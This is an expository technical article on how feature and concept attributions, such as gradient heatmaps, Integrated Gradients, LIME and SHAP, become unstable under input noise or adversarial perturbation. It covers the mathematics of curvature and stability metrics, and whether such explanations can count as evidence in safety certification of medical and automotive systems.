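# Stability of feature and concept attributions under input noise, and their use as evidence in safety certification

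## What is an attribution, and what counts as evidence in safety certification?

A feature attribution scores each input feature of a machine-learning model by how much it contributed to one particular output. The features may be pixels or regions of an image, or measurements such as blood pressure. For images, software usually overlays the scores on the picture as a heatmap, also called a "saliency map". A concept attribution instead scores a human-named concept, such as "striped" or "lesion edge". Researchers developed both because a deep neural network computes its output through millions of learned parameters that nobody can interpret directly. An attribution is stable if it stays roughly the same when the input changes slightly. Many attributions are unstable, which matters most when someone wants to use them as evidence that a medical device or a vehicle's perception system is safe.

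Zhang, Chao and colleagues, in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI* (2023), demonstrated the problem on chest X-rays. They trained a neural network to recognise five findings, including atelectasis, the partial collapse of a lung. The network gave one X-ray a 58.1% probability of atelectasis. The researchers then changed that image's pixel values very slightly. The prediction stayed the same, but the heatmaps from all seven attribution methods moved towards the top right corner, as the researchers intended. Anyone who saw only the new heatmaps would conclude that the network had based its diagnosis on a patch in that corner.

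The same happened across the test set. The network separated patients with and without the findings equally well before and after the alteration, but the old and new heatmaps had little in common. Two radiologists practised on 150 labelled pairs, then tried to pick out the altered image in 270 more. Neither could do so reliably. Guessing would give about 135 correct answers. The radiologist with 15 years of experience in chest imaging got 121, and the one with two years got 63. A score of 63 is too low to be bad luck, so this reader may have left pairs unanswered or mistaken the original for the altered image.

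### How attribution methods arrive at their scores

The methods below take a trained model and one input $x$ with features $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and explain the model's score $f(x)$ for a class such as "atelectasis". They define "contribution" to this score differently.

The input gradient is the simplest. In the version that Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Explainability*, credit to Simonyan and colleagues, feature $i$ receives

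$$A_i = \left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

A large value means that a tiny change in pixel $i$ would change the score quickly. This describes how the score behaves near $x$, not how much the pixel contributed to it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the difference with the function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. The function rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$, then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, even though increasing the input from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

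Their own method, Integrated Gradients, repairs this by adding up the gradients along the straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the actual input. The baseline is an input that stands for "nothing there", such as a black image:

$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the feature's attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the whole rise in the output. The attributions always sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan call completeness. The drawback is that the result depends on the choice of baseline.

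Grad-CAM works at a coarser level. A convolutional network passes an image through layers of small filters, and each filter $k$ in the last such layer produces a grid $A^k$ that records where in the image its pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, average the gradient of the class score over the $Z$ cells of each grid to obtain a weight, then add up the weighted grids and keep only the positive part:

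$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

In two of the networks studied, Grad-CAM's map has 14 × 14 cells, which software then stretches to the size of the image. Grad-CAM can therefore point to a region but not to a single pixel.

LIME needs no access to the inside of the model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divide an image into patches of similar pixels ("super-pixels"), grey out random selections of them, and record the model's score for each damaged copy. They then look for a simple model $g$, typically a weighted sum over the patches, that imitates $f$ near $x$:

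$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the error of the imitation, $\pi_x$ gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity. The weights of the selected $g$ are the attribution.

Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. For a model, the features are the players and the output is the payoff. Feature $i$ receives the average change in the output when it joins a set $T$ of other features, with weights that treat every order of joining alike:

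$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|T|!\,(|F|-|T|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(T\cup\{i\}) - v(T)\big]$$

$F$ is the set of all features, and $v(T)$ is the output when the model has only the features in $T$. Most trained models cannot run with inputs missing, so someone has to choose how to define $v(T)$. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, which defines $v(T)$ as the model's expected output given the features in $T$. The number of sets doubles with every added feature, so practical versions of SHAP estimate the sum by sampling or weighted regression, often assuming that the features are independent.

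Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can each obey their own rules and still disagree. In an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, the function is $\min(x_1, x_2)$, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller value all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values assign ½ to each, because raising either one alone leaves the minimum at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result over the other is somewhat subjective. A statement such as "the model relied on $x_1$" is therefore incomplete without the method and the baseline.

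Heatmaps are also ambiguous because a bright patch over a zebra does not show whether the model responded to the stripes or to the animal's outline. Concept attributions address this. *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (Fresz, Göbels and colleagues, 2024; XAI is short for explainable AI) describes them as methods that break a decision down into concepts people understand. A common technique represents each concept as a direction in the network's internal activations.

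### Input noise and worst-case perturbation

Input noise is small random change not intended to cause harm, such as sensor noise, image compression, or a patient moving during a scan. A worst-case perturbation is the small change that alters the explanation most, and finding it takes a deliberate search. In both cases, the failure of interest is that the attribution changes while the predicted class stays the same. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, write this as $f(x) = f(x')$ but $h_f(x) \neq h_f(x')$, where $x'$ is the altered input, $f$ here stands for the predicted class, and $h_f$ for the attribution.

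Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, ran both tests. They added Gaussian noise to an image of a handwritten digit; the predicted probability barely moved, but the explanations varied considerably, and those from LIME changed dramatically. They also searched a small neighbourhood of each input for the point that maximised

$$\frac{\lVert h(x) - h(x')\rVert_2}{\lVert x - x'\rVert_2}$$

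that is, the change in the explanation per unit of change in the input. For a photograph of a bullmastiff the search found a near-identical image to which the network gave the same class with probability 0.7307 instead of 0.7308, and a gradient heatmap that looked nothing like the first. Such a search runs on a limited budget (at most 200 evaluations per input in their main experiments), so the change it finds is a lower limit on the true worst case.

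A search for a misleading neighbour can show that one exists, but not how often a camera or scanner would produce it. A noise test estimates how much explanations move in ordinary use, but an explanation can pass it even when a search would find a neighbour that overturns it. The chest X-ray experiment by Zhang and colleagues was a search. Although they define robustness in terms of random transformations of the image, they used an optimiser to move the heatmaps to a chosen spot. The result is therefore weak evidence about a hospital's everyday images. However, the heatmaps from all seven methods moved together, which is strong evidence that agreement among several heatmaps is not a safeguard. Measuring stability in everyday use requires tests like those in *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers at the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA)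 varied the radiation dose of synthetic mammograms.

### Certification and the safety case

Certification is a decision by a regulator or assessment body that a product meets safety requirements. Who decides, and on what basis, varies. In the United States, the FDA clears most moderate-risk medical devices after the manufacturer shows that the new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. In the European Union, notified bodies rather than a central agency assess ordinary devices. A notified body is an independent organisation designated by a member state. It examines the manufacturer's quality system and technical documentation and issues a certificate, and the manufacturer then puts the CE mark on the device. Road vehicles in Europe and many other countries need type approval, in which a government authority approves a model of vehicle or component, largely based on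 tests. The manufacturer must ensure that every unit it builds matches the approved type.

Whatever the procedure, somebody has to set out why the product is safe enough. A safety case does this in a structured way. It states a claim, gives the evidence for it, and supplies the argument that leads from the evidence to the claim, with the assumptions in the open. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, work through a simplified example in which a neural network must recognise stop signs. The claim is that the network misses a stop sign, without any warning that it may be wrong, with a probability below 0.002, and they ask for 99.99% confidence in it. The evidence is a test on 100,000 images with stop signs, in which the network may miss fewer than 149. (A miss rate of exactly 0.002 would give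 about 200; the stricter limit pays for the high confidence.)

The test result holds for the road only if the images represent German public roads, their labels are right, and the car stays where the test applies. The test no longer applies if the car crosses into France or the design of the sign changes. Kläs and colleagues count every use outside the tested scope as a failure. If such use makes up 0.05% of cases, the network needs a failure rate of about 0.15% in the test instead of 0.2%.

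Attributions are not part of that calculation, because a heatmap does not measure how often the network misses a sign. They could, however, support the argument. Suppose the manufacturer claims that the network recognises the sign by its shape and lettering, and not by the pole or the junction behind it. If that is true, it is more plausible that the measured rate also holds at junctions missing from the test set. An attribution could, in principle, be evidence for the manufacturer's claim.

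Evidence is admissible in a safety case if it is of a kind that can bear on the claim, even if it is weak or wrong. It is sufficient if, together with the rest of the case, it is enough to accept the claim. A test on 100 stop-sign images without any misses is admissible for the claim about the miss rate but far from sufficient, since at 99.99% confidence it only rules out miss rates above about 9%. A survey in which engineers find the heatmaps convincing is not admissible for that claim, however many engineers take part. It measures plausibility, the agreement between an explanation and what a human expert would point to. The claim about shape and lettering requires evidence of fidelity, the agreement between the explanation and what the model computed.

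### Three uses of an explanation

The strength of evidence needed from an explanation depends on who relies on it, and a developer debugging a model needs little. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a text classifier to distinguish postings about Christianity from postings about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME's explanation of a single posting gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. The developers could check the data for this problem, since "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. One explanation was enough to expose the fault, and if it had been wrong, checking it would have taken only a few minutes. Stability is not even clearly desirable in debugging. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola point out that someone who wants an exact trace from output back to input may want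 to see the model's reliance on background noise, even if that reliance is erratic.

By contrast, a doctor who is shown a heatmap next to a diagnosis usually sees only one, for one patient, and cannot open the training data to check it. Sundararajan and colleagues hoped that the highlighted part of a scan would help doctors understand a model's weaknesses and compensate for them. The relevant evidence for this use is how the explanation behaves on images of clinical quality and whether people make better decisions with it than without it. Lago and colleagues list the second of these, usefulness, as a separate criterion, and cite a study in which readers of medical images did worse when researchers showed them deliberately wrong computer marks.

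An assessor needs the most evidence, because certification also covers inputs that nobody has examined. A bad heatmap can reveal a fault, but good heatmaps, however many, do not rule out a fault on the next image without a further argument linking the examined images to the rest. Fresz and colleagues interviewed 15 specialists in explainable AI and certification in early 2024, who made a similar distinction. They said explanations help developers find biases and failures, but expected them to contribute little to certification, which relies on comprehensive and correct information about a system. The sample was small and recruited from the interviewers' own networks in German-speaking countries, but the interviewees' reasoning does not depend on the sample size.

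### Words with two meanings

Some papers use "certified" for mathematical results that no regulator has reviewed. Anani and colleagues call a pixel certified when a calculation shows, with high statistical confidence, that no input change up to a given size would move it into or out of the set of most important pixels. This is a stability guarantee, a mathematical bound on how much an explanation, or the prediction it supports, can change. From here on, "certification" means only the decision of a regulator or assessment body.

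"Consistency" also has more than one meaning. Lago and colleagues use it for stability, while Lundberg and Lee use it for a rule about how an attribution must respond when the model itself changes. Below, "sensitivity" means the measured size of the change in an explanation under a small input change, so a low value is good. Zhang and colleagues use it to mean that the heatmap changes when the prediction does, so for them a high value is good.

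## Why can an explanation change when the prediction does not?

Many attribution methods use the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes with the input rather than how large the output is. Two inputs can therefore have the same output and very different attributions. One example is the function $f(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2)$, which a small ReLU network can compute because for positive inputs $\max(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$.

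At (1.00, 0.99) the output is 1.00. Since $x_1$ is larger, a tiny change in $x_1$ changes the output and a tiny change in $x_2$ does not, so the gradient is (1, 0). At (0.99, 1.00) the output is still 1.00, but the gradient is (0, 1). Moving each feature by 0.01 has shifted the whole attribution from $x_1$ to $x_2$.

| | At (1.00, 0.99) | At (0.99, 1.00) |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
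| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0.5, 0) | (0.50, 0) | (0.48, 0.02) |
| Shapley values, missing feature = 0 | (0.505, 0.495) | (0.495, 0.505) |

With the zero baseline, the Integrated Gradients attribution flips because the straight line from (0, 0) to each input stays on the same side of the boundary $x_1 = x_2$ as that input. From the baseline (0.5, 0), the line to the second input crosses the boundary only in its last 2%, so nearly all the gradients along it are the same as for the first input, and the attribution hardly changes.

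Shapley values barely move with either input. The model outputs 1.00 with $x_1$ alone, 0.99 with $x_2$ alone and 1.00 with both, so

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(1.00 - 0) + \tfrac12(1.00 - 0.99) = 0.505$$

and $\phi_2 = 0.495$. The formula contains only outputs, no gradients. With a fixed baseline, if none of those outputs changes by more than $d$, no Shapley value can change by more than $2d$. The order of the two features still swaps, however, so a metric that looks only at rankings would report a complete reversal here too.

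Random noise can produce the flip without any search. Suppose a sensor adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.01 to each feature. The gap $x_1 - x_2$ is 0.01 before noise, and the noise on the gap has standard deviation $0.01\sqrt{2} \approx 0.014$. The gap therefore becomes negative, flipping the gradient, in about 24% of readings, although the output typically moves by only about 1%.

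### Curvature

For a smooth function, the second derivatives determine how much the gradient changes. Collect them in a matrix $H$, the Hessian. A small change $\delta$ in the input then has these effects:

$$\nabla f(x+\delta) - \nabla f(x) \approx H\delta, \qquad f(x+\delta) - f(x) \approx \nabla f(x)\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta$$

A linear model has Hessian $H = 0$, so its gradient never changes. In a curved model, a step of length $r$ at right angles to the gradient, in a direction with curvature $\lambda$, changes the gradient by $\lambda r$ but the output by only $\tfrac12\lambda r^2$, because the first-order term is zero. With $\lambda = 100$ and $r = 0.01$, the gradient changes by 1 and the output by 0.005. An image with $n$ pixel values has $n-1$ independent directions at right angles to the gradient, so there are many ways to change the explanation while barely changing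 the prediction.

Random noise and a deliberate search exploit this curvature differently. For Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every feature, and for the worst step of length at most $r$,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert H\varepsilon\rVert^2 = \sigma^2\lVert H\rVert_F^2, \qquad \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le r}\lVert H\delta\rVert = r\,\lVert H\rVert_2$$

Here $\lVert H\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared curvatures over all principal directions, and $\lVert H\rVert_2$ is the largest single curvature, ignoring its sign. A fair comparison needs steps of equal length. Gaussian noise in $n$ dimensions has length of about $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, so set $r = \sigma\sqrt{n}$. The typical random change divided by the worst-case change is then

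$$\frac{\lVert H\rVert_F}{\sqrt{n}\,\lVert H\rVert_2}$$

Random noise usually moves the gradient less than the worst step of the same length, because noise spreads its length over all directions and most of them have little curvature. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the model curves in only one direction, random noise moves the gradient 1/388 as far as the worst step. If it curves equally in 1,000 directions, noise moves the gradient about 1/12 as far. If it curved equally in every direction, noise would move the gradient as far as the worst step, however many pixels the image had.

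### Where the approximation fails

In the $\max$ example, $H$ is zero on both sides of the line $x_1 = x_2$ and does not exist on the line itself. The formula $H\delta$ therefore predicts no change in the gradient, but the gradient jumps when the input crosses the line. The same happens in every ReLU network, because these networks consist of linear pieces joined at kinks. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, describes the prediction as piecewise linear and the attribution as piecewise constant.

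The gradient jumps by the same amount however small the step across the kink. It changes by 100 times as much as the input between (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00), and by 1,000 times as much between (1.000, 0.999) and (0.999, 1.000). This ratio grows without bound as the step shrinks.

Theorists usually avoid this problem by replacing ReLU with a smooth approximation called softplus, $\frac{1}{\beta}\ln(1+e^{\beta x})$, whose second derivative is at most $\beta/4$. A larger $\beta$ gives a sharper bend. In the example, the gradient at (1.00, 0.99) is practically (1, 0) for $\beta = 1000$, (0.73, 0.27) for $\beta = 100$ and (0.525, 0.475) for $\beta = 10$. With $\beta = 10$, a small change in the input barely changes the gradient, but the function's output at that point is 1.06 instead of 1.00. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*,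 also treat ReLU directly. They represent its second derivative as a Dirac delta, an infinitely narrow spike of area 1 at the kink, and derive a bound that depends only on the network's weights.

### How researchers found the problem

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) compared the effects of random and deliberate changes to 512 photographs that a network classified correctly. They tested the gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input. As a baseline, they moved every pixel value up or down by 8 at random. On average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000. The overall shape of the heatmaps changed little, and the changes were mainly in small pockets within them.

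Searching for a perturbation changed the explanations far more. In a photograph of a trailer truck, it moved the heatmap from the truck to a cloud above it, while the network still recognised a trailer truck. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to mislead, as expected of a method that averages over a whole line. Ghorbani and colleagues also found small images more resistant than large ones and took this as support for the role of dimension. The small and large images went through different networks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

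A year later, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested LIME and SHAP on artificial data with two features. Both methods gave steady explanations of a linear classifier, but their explanations of a two-layer neural network varied considerably between neighbouring points. The curvature argument predicts this difference, although neither method computes a gradient.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that a search can produce almost any heatmap it aims for. Given a target heatmap $h^t$, they looked for a nearby image $x'$ that minimised

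$$\lVert h(x') - h^t\rVert^2 + \gamma\,\lVert g(x') - g(x)\rVert^2$$

where $h$ is the attribution, $g$ the vector of network outputs, and $\gamma$ the weight on keeping those outputs the same. They gave a photograph of a dog the heatmap of a cat, and another image a heatmap that spelled out a sentence. They repeated the search on 100 images for each of six attribution methods. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the output was around 0.001.

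Their explanation is geometric. All inputs with the same output form a surface, and the gradient at each point is perpendicular to it. If the surface bends sharply, a short walk along it turns the gradient a long way while the output stays constant. In the $\max$ example, the inputs with output 1.00 form a right-angled corner at (1, 1), and the two inputs lie on either side of it. For softplus networks, Dombrowski and colleagues proved that

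$$\lVert h(p) - h(q)\rVert \le |\lambda_{\max}|\, d(p,q) \le \beta C\, d(p,q)$$

where $h$ is the gradient scaled to length 1, $\lambda_{\max}$ is the sharpest curvature of the surface nearby, $d$ is the walking distance along the surface, and $C$ depends on the network's weights. The walking distance can be much longer than the straight line between $p$ and $q$, so two nearly identical images can be far apart in the sense that matters here.

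The theorem sets an upper limit, so it guarantees that low curvature prevents large changes, but not that high curvature causes them in a given image. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, where they changed the curvature through training. They raised the learning rate, the size of each adjustment during training, which tends to steer a network away from sharply curved solutions. For ResNet-50, an image classifier, the average worst-case change in the direction of the gradient fell from 0.61 to 0.10, on a scale where 2 means a complete reversal. If the output stays exactly the same, these values correspond to angles of about 36 and 6 degrees. Accuracy rose from 77% to 83%.

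A higher learning rate affects more than curvature, so this result alone does not show that curvature is the cause. But four other training changes meant to reduce curvature also lowered the figure, to between 0.10 and 0.30. Together, these results are good evidence that curvature matters for gradient-based attributions.

The argument does not carry over to attribution methods that directly use the attention weights of vision transformers. These networks divide an image into patches, and the weights determine how much each patch draws on the others. The weights for each patch must add up to 1, and Mehrpanah and colleagues show that how much they can change depends on how strongly they can concentrate on a few patches. Raising the learning rate allows more concentration, which is why it often failed to steady attention-based attributions even though it steadied the gradients.

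### Splitting the change into two terms

Curvature explains why gradients change, but an attribution built from gradients can damp or amplify that change. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, separate the two effects. Their method, ERIG, follows the line from a baseline to the input, as Integrated Gradients does. At each point $t$ on the line, it takes the rate $\dot f(t)$ at which the output is rising and divides it among the features with weights that add up to 1:

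$$A_i = \int_0^1 w_i(t)\,\dot f(t)\,dt, \qquad w_i = \frac{\exp(g_i^2/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(g_j^2/\tau)}$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient for feature $i$, and $\tau$ controls how evenly the features share. When the input changes slightly, the attribution changes by approximately

$$\Delta A_i \approx \int_0^1 w_i\,\Delta\dot f\,dt + \int_0^1 \Delta w_i\,\dot f\,dt$$

The left-hand integral is the model-response term: the output now rises differently along the line. The right-hand integral is the weight-variation term: the method now divides the rise differently among the features. For an input change of length $\lVert\eta\rVert$, Myana and colleagues bound them by

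$$\left(L_f + \tfrac12 L_g\,\ell\right)\lVert\eta\rVert \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{L_f^2\,L_g\,\ell}{2\tau}\,\lVert\eta\rVert$$

respectively, where $L_f$ is the steepest slope of the model, $L_g$ the fastest rate at which its gradient can change, and $\ell$ the length of the line. Raising $\tau$ shrinks only the bound on the weight-variation term.

In the $\max$ example with a zero baseline, the output rises steadily from 0 to 1.00 along the path from the baseline to either input, so the model-response term is zero and the entire change comes from the weights. At $\tau = 3$, which Myana and colleagues found to work well across several networks, ERIG's attribution changes from (0.58, 0.42) to (0.42, 0.58) instead of flipping completely. At $\tau = 30$, it changes from (0.508, 0.492) to (0.492, 0.508). As $\tau$ grows further, both features' attributions approach 0.5 regardless of which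 feature is larger, so the explanation becomes almost perfectly stable but no longer shows which feature set the output.

The reported gains need the same caution. For ResNet-101, the largest change in attribution found among 50 random perturbations per image averaged 0.000086 for ERIG and 0.687 for Integrated Gradients, a factor of about 8,000. When the change is divided by the size of the attribution, the factor falls to 28, so much of the 8,000-fold difference seems to come from ERIG's heatmaps having smaller values. Those heatmaps were still informative in the networks tested, because ERIG ranked pixels about as well as the best competing methods when pixels were removed or restored in order of their scores.

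The bounds also hold only for ERIG's own weights and for small changes, and they assume that the gradient varies continuously, which is not true at ReLU kinks. For ReLU networks, Myana and colleagues apply the theorem to a slightly blurred copy of the network, but $L_g$ can grow as the blur gets weaker. In the $\max$ example, ERIG's attributions jump by 0.17 per feature at $\tau = 3$, however close together the two inputs are.

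### Variation from sampling and retraining

Some explanations vary even when the input stays exactly the same. LIME and practical versions of SHAP rely on random sampling, so two runs can disagree. A common way to estimate Shapley values is to add the features in random orders and average what each contributes. In the $\max$ example at (1.00, 0.99), $x_1$ contributes 1.00 if it comes first and 0.01 if it comes second. The average over 100 random orders has a standard deviation of about 0.05, five times the true difference between the two features, so $x_1$ would come out ahead in only 54% of runs. Sampling is unnecessary with two features, which have only two orders, but with hundreds of features there are too many orders to compute them all.

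Running the method several times on the unchanged input, before testing any noisy inputs, measures the spread caused by sampling error. Without that step, sampling error looks like sensitivity to the input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found LIME and SHAP less stable than gradient methods, but their measure does not separate sampling error from sensitivity to the input. It can also exaggerate the error, because it divides the change in the explanation by a very small change in the input.

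Retraining a network can also change its explanations, because training starts from random parameter values and presents the examples in random order. In *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand trained 30 copies of the same network on the same photographs. The copies were almost equally accurate, at 87.4% to 89.1%, but their gradient heatmaps for the same image differed widely. The average heatmap, which shows what the networks had in common, was 0.59 times as large as the variation around it. For a picture of a golf ball, some heatmaps highlighted areas with almost no overlap.

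In a separate comparison, starting all copies from the same parameter values raised this ratio only from 0.69 to 0.83, so the random order of the examples also matters. Explanations from LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, also varied. Those from Grad-CAM at the last layer varied less.

Averaging the heatmaps of $n$ networks reduces the variation in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so 30 networks would raise the ratio from 0.59 to about 3.2. This suits Woerl and colleagues, who want to learn which features in the data relate to an outcome, such as the growth of a tumour. An assessor, however, needs to know about the one network in the device, and the average may describe none of the 30. Because networks vary in this way, heatmaps from one version of a model are not evidence about the next version, even if the manufacturer retrains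 it on the same data and reaches the same accuracy.

### Is the method at fault, or has the model changed?

Sampling error is a fault of the method, since neither the model nor the input has changed. Retraining changes the model, so two different heatmaps may both be right. Researchers disagree about whether the method is at fault when the explanation changes because the same network receives a slightly different input.

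Ghorbani and colleagues defend the methods. They argue that the gradients at the original and perturbed inputs are each correct for their own input, so if the two heatmaps differ, the network itself is fragile. Nielsen and colleagues instead want every explanation method to ignore small changes that leave the decision alone and to react to attacks that alter it. By that rule, the gradient fails in the $\max$ example even though it is correct at both inputs. For Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, how stable an explanation should be depends on its purpose. Someone who wants to understand the phenomenon behind the data, and not just trace one output, may need an explanation that is more stable than the model.

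The disagreement is largely about how big a change the explanation should cover. At (1.00, 0.99), the gradient (1, 0) implies that the output follows $x_1$ alone, which is exactly true as long as $x_1$ falls by no more than 0.01. If $x_1$ falls by 0.10, the output falls by only 0.01, because $x_2$ then determines it. The gradient describes the model correctly, but only within a range no wider than the sensor noise in the example.

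For safety evidence, the range of inputs over which an explanation holds matters more than what causes it to change. A camera's pixel values vary slightly even between images of the same scene. If a manufacturer claims that a network recognises stop signs by their lettering, an explanation that is correct for only one exact set of pixel values is weak support for that claim. Such an explanation may still be useful to an assessor, because it shows that the network's local response changes within the camera's noise.

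Stabilising an explanation has a drawback if the explanation then describes a different function from the one making the predictions. In 2019, Dombrowski and colleagues proposed keeping the ReLU network for predictions and computing the explanation from a softplus version. Mehrpanah and colleagues tested such a replacement in a trained ResNet-50. The sensitivity of its explanations fell to 0.00, but its accuracy fell to 10%, the level expected from guessing among the ten classes.

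## How is the stability of an explanation measured?

To test stability, researchers change the input slightly, compute the explanation again and compare it with the original. The result depends on the measure they use to compare the two. In the $\max(x_1, x_2)$ example, moving the input from (1.00, 0.99) to (0.99, 1.00) changes the gradient by 100 times as much distance as the Shapley values, so only the gradient looks unstable by that measure. Both look unstable if researchers compare feature rankings instead, because the top feature changes from $x_1$ to $x_2$ in both explanations.

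### How far the scores move

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola search for the neighbour $x'$ of an input $x$ that maximises the ratio $\lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert_2/\lVert x-x'\rVert_2$, where $h$ is the attribution, and call the maximum a local Lipschitz estimate. The two inputs in the example are $0.01\sqrt2$ apart. The gradient changes by $\sqrt2$ and the Shapley values by $0.01\sqrt2$, so the ratios are 100 and 1. Other neighbours of (1.00, 0.99) give larger ratios, up to about 200 for the gradient, because the boundary $x_1 = x_2$ is only half as far away as (0.99, 1.00), and up to about 1.14 for the Shapley values. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that no single value is ideal for every application, and they use the estimate only to compare methods. COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, has categorical features, which cannot change by 0.01, so there they searched among real test cases instead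 of a continuous neighbourhood.

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, leave out the division and define maximum sensitivity as

$$S_{\max}(x,r) = \max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert\le r}\lVert h(x')-h(x)\rVert$$

Near a ReLU kink, the Lipschitz ratio is unbounded, but this quantity stays finite as long as the scores are finite. However, it depends heavily on the radius $r$. For the gradient at (1.00, 0.99), it is 0 for every $r$ below 0.007 and 1.41 for every $r$ above 0.0071.

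Average sensitivity, which Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020) define in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, weights each change by the probability $p(x')$ of the altered input:

$$S_{\text{avg}}(x,r) = \int_{\mathcal N_r}\lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert\,p(x')\,dx'$$

Here $\mathcal N_r$ is the set of inputs within distance $r$ of $x$ that have the same model output as $x$. In the example, Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.01 flips the gradient in 24% of cases. If the test accepts every noisy reading, the average is about 0.24 × 1.41 = 0.34.

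### Ranks and regions

People who look at a heatmap mostly notice which areas are brightest. Several metrics therefore ignore the size of the scores and compare only their order or location. Top-$k$ overlap is the share of the $k$ highest-scoring features that stay in the top $k$:

$$O_k = \frac{|T_k(x)\cap T_k(x')|}{k}$$

Ghorbani and colleagues used this measure when they reported a figure of under 30% for the top 1,000 pixels. Its values need to be compared with chance, and two random sets of 1,000 pixels from a 224 × 224 image share about 2% of their pixels. *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (2021) applies the measure to the top half of the words in a sentence, where two random selections share 50% on average.

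Intersection over union (IoU) divides the area that two regions share by the area they cover together, $|A\cap B|/|A\cup B|$. For two sets of equal size, an overlap of 50% corresponds to an IoU of 0.33. To get regions from a heatmap, the tester must choose a threshold, often a fraction of the highest score. Suppose every pixel in a sign scores 0.6, the brightest pixel elsewhere in the image scores 1.0, and the threshold is half the maximum. If the brightest pixel rises to 1.3, the threshold rises to 0.65 and the whole sign drops out of the region, although its scores have not changed.

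Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of all $n$ features. If $d_i$ is the number of places by which feature $i$ moves, and there are no ties,

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Spearman's rank correlation runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for a complete reversal. In images, thousands of background pixels with scores near zero can dominate it. *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* replaces negative values with 0 so that they do not lower the average. That also raises the score of meaningless explanations. Random rankings of the words in a ten-word sentence would average about 0.13 instead of 0.

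The structural similarity index (SSIM) comes from image processing. It compares two heatmaps $a$ and $b$ window by window, using the means $\mu$, the variances $\sigma^2$ and the covariance $\sigma_{ab}$ of the scores in each window:

$$\text{SSIM}(a,b)=\frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b+c_1)(2\sigma_{ab}+c_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+c_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+c_2)}$$

The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero. The final score is the average over all windows and equals 1 for identical heatmaps. Areas that are blank in both heatmaps count as perfect matches. If a bright spot covering 2% of an otherwise blank heatmap moves to another place, roughly 96% of the image still matches, so SSIM can stay above 0.9 while IoU falls to 0.

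For the two inputs in the $\max$ example, the verdicts are:

| Measure | Gradient | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz ratio for this pair | 100 | 1 |
| Distance moved | 1.41 | 0.014 |
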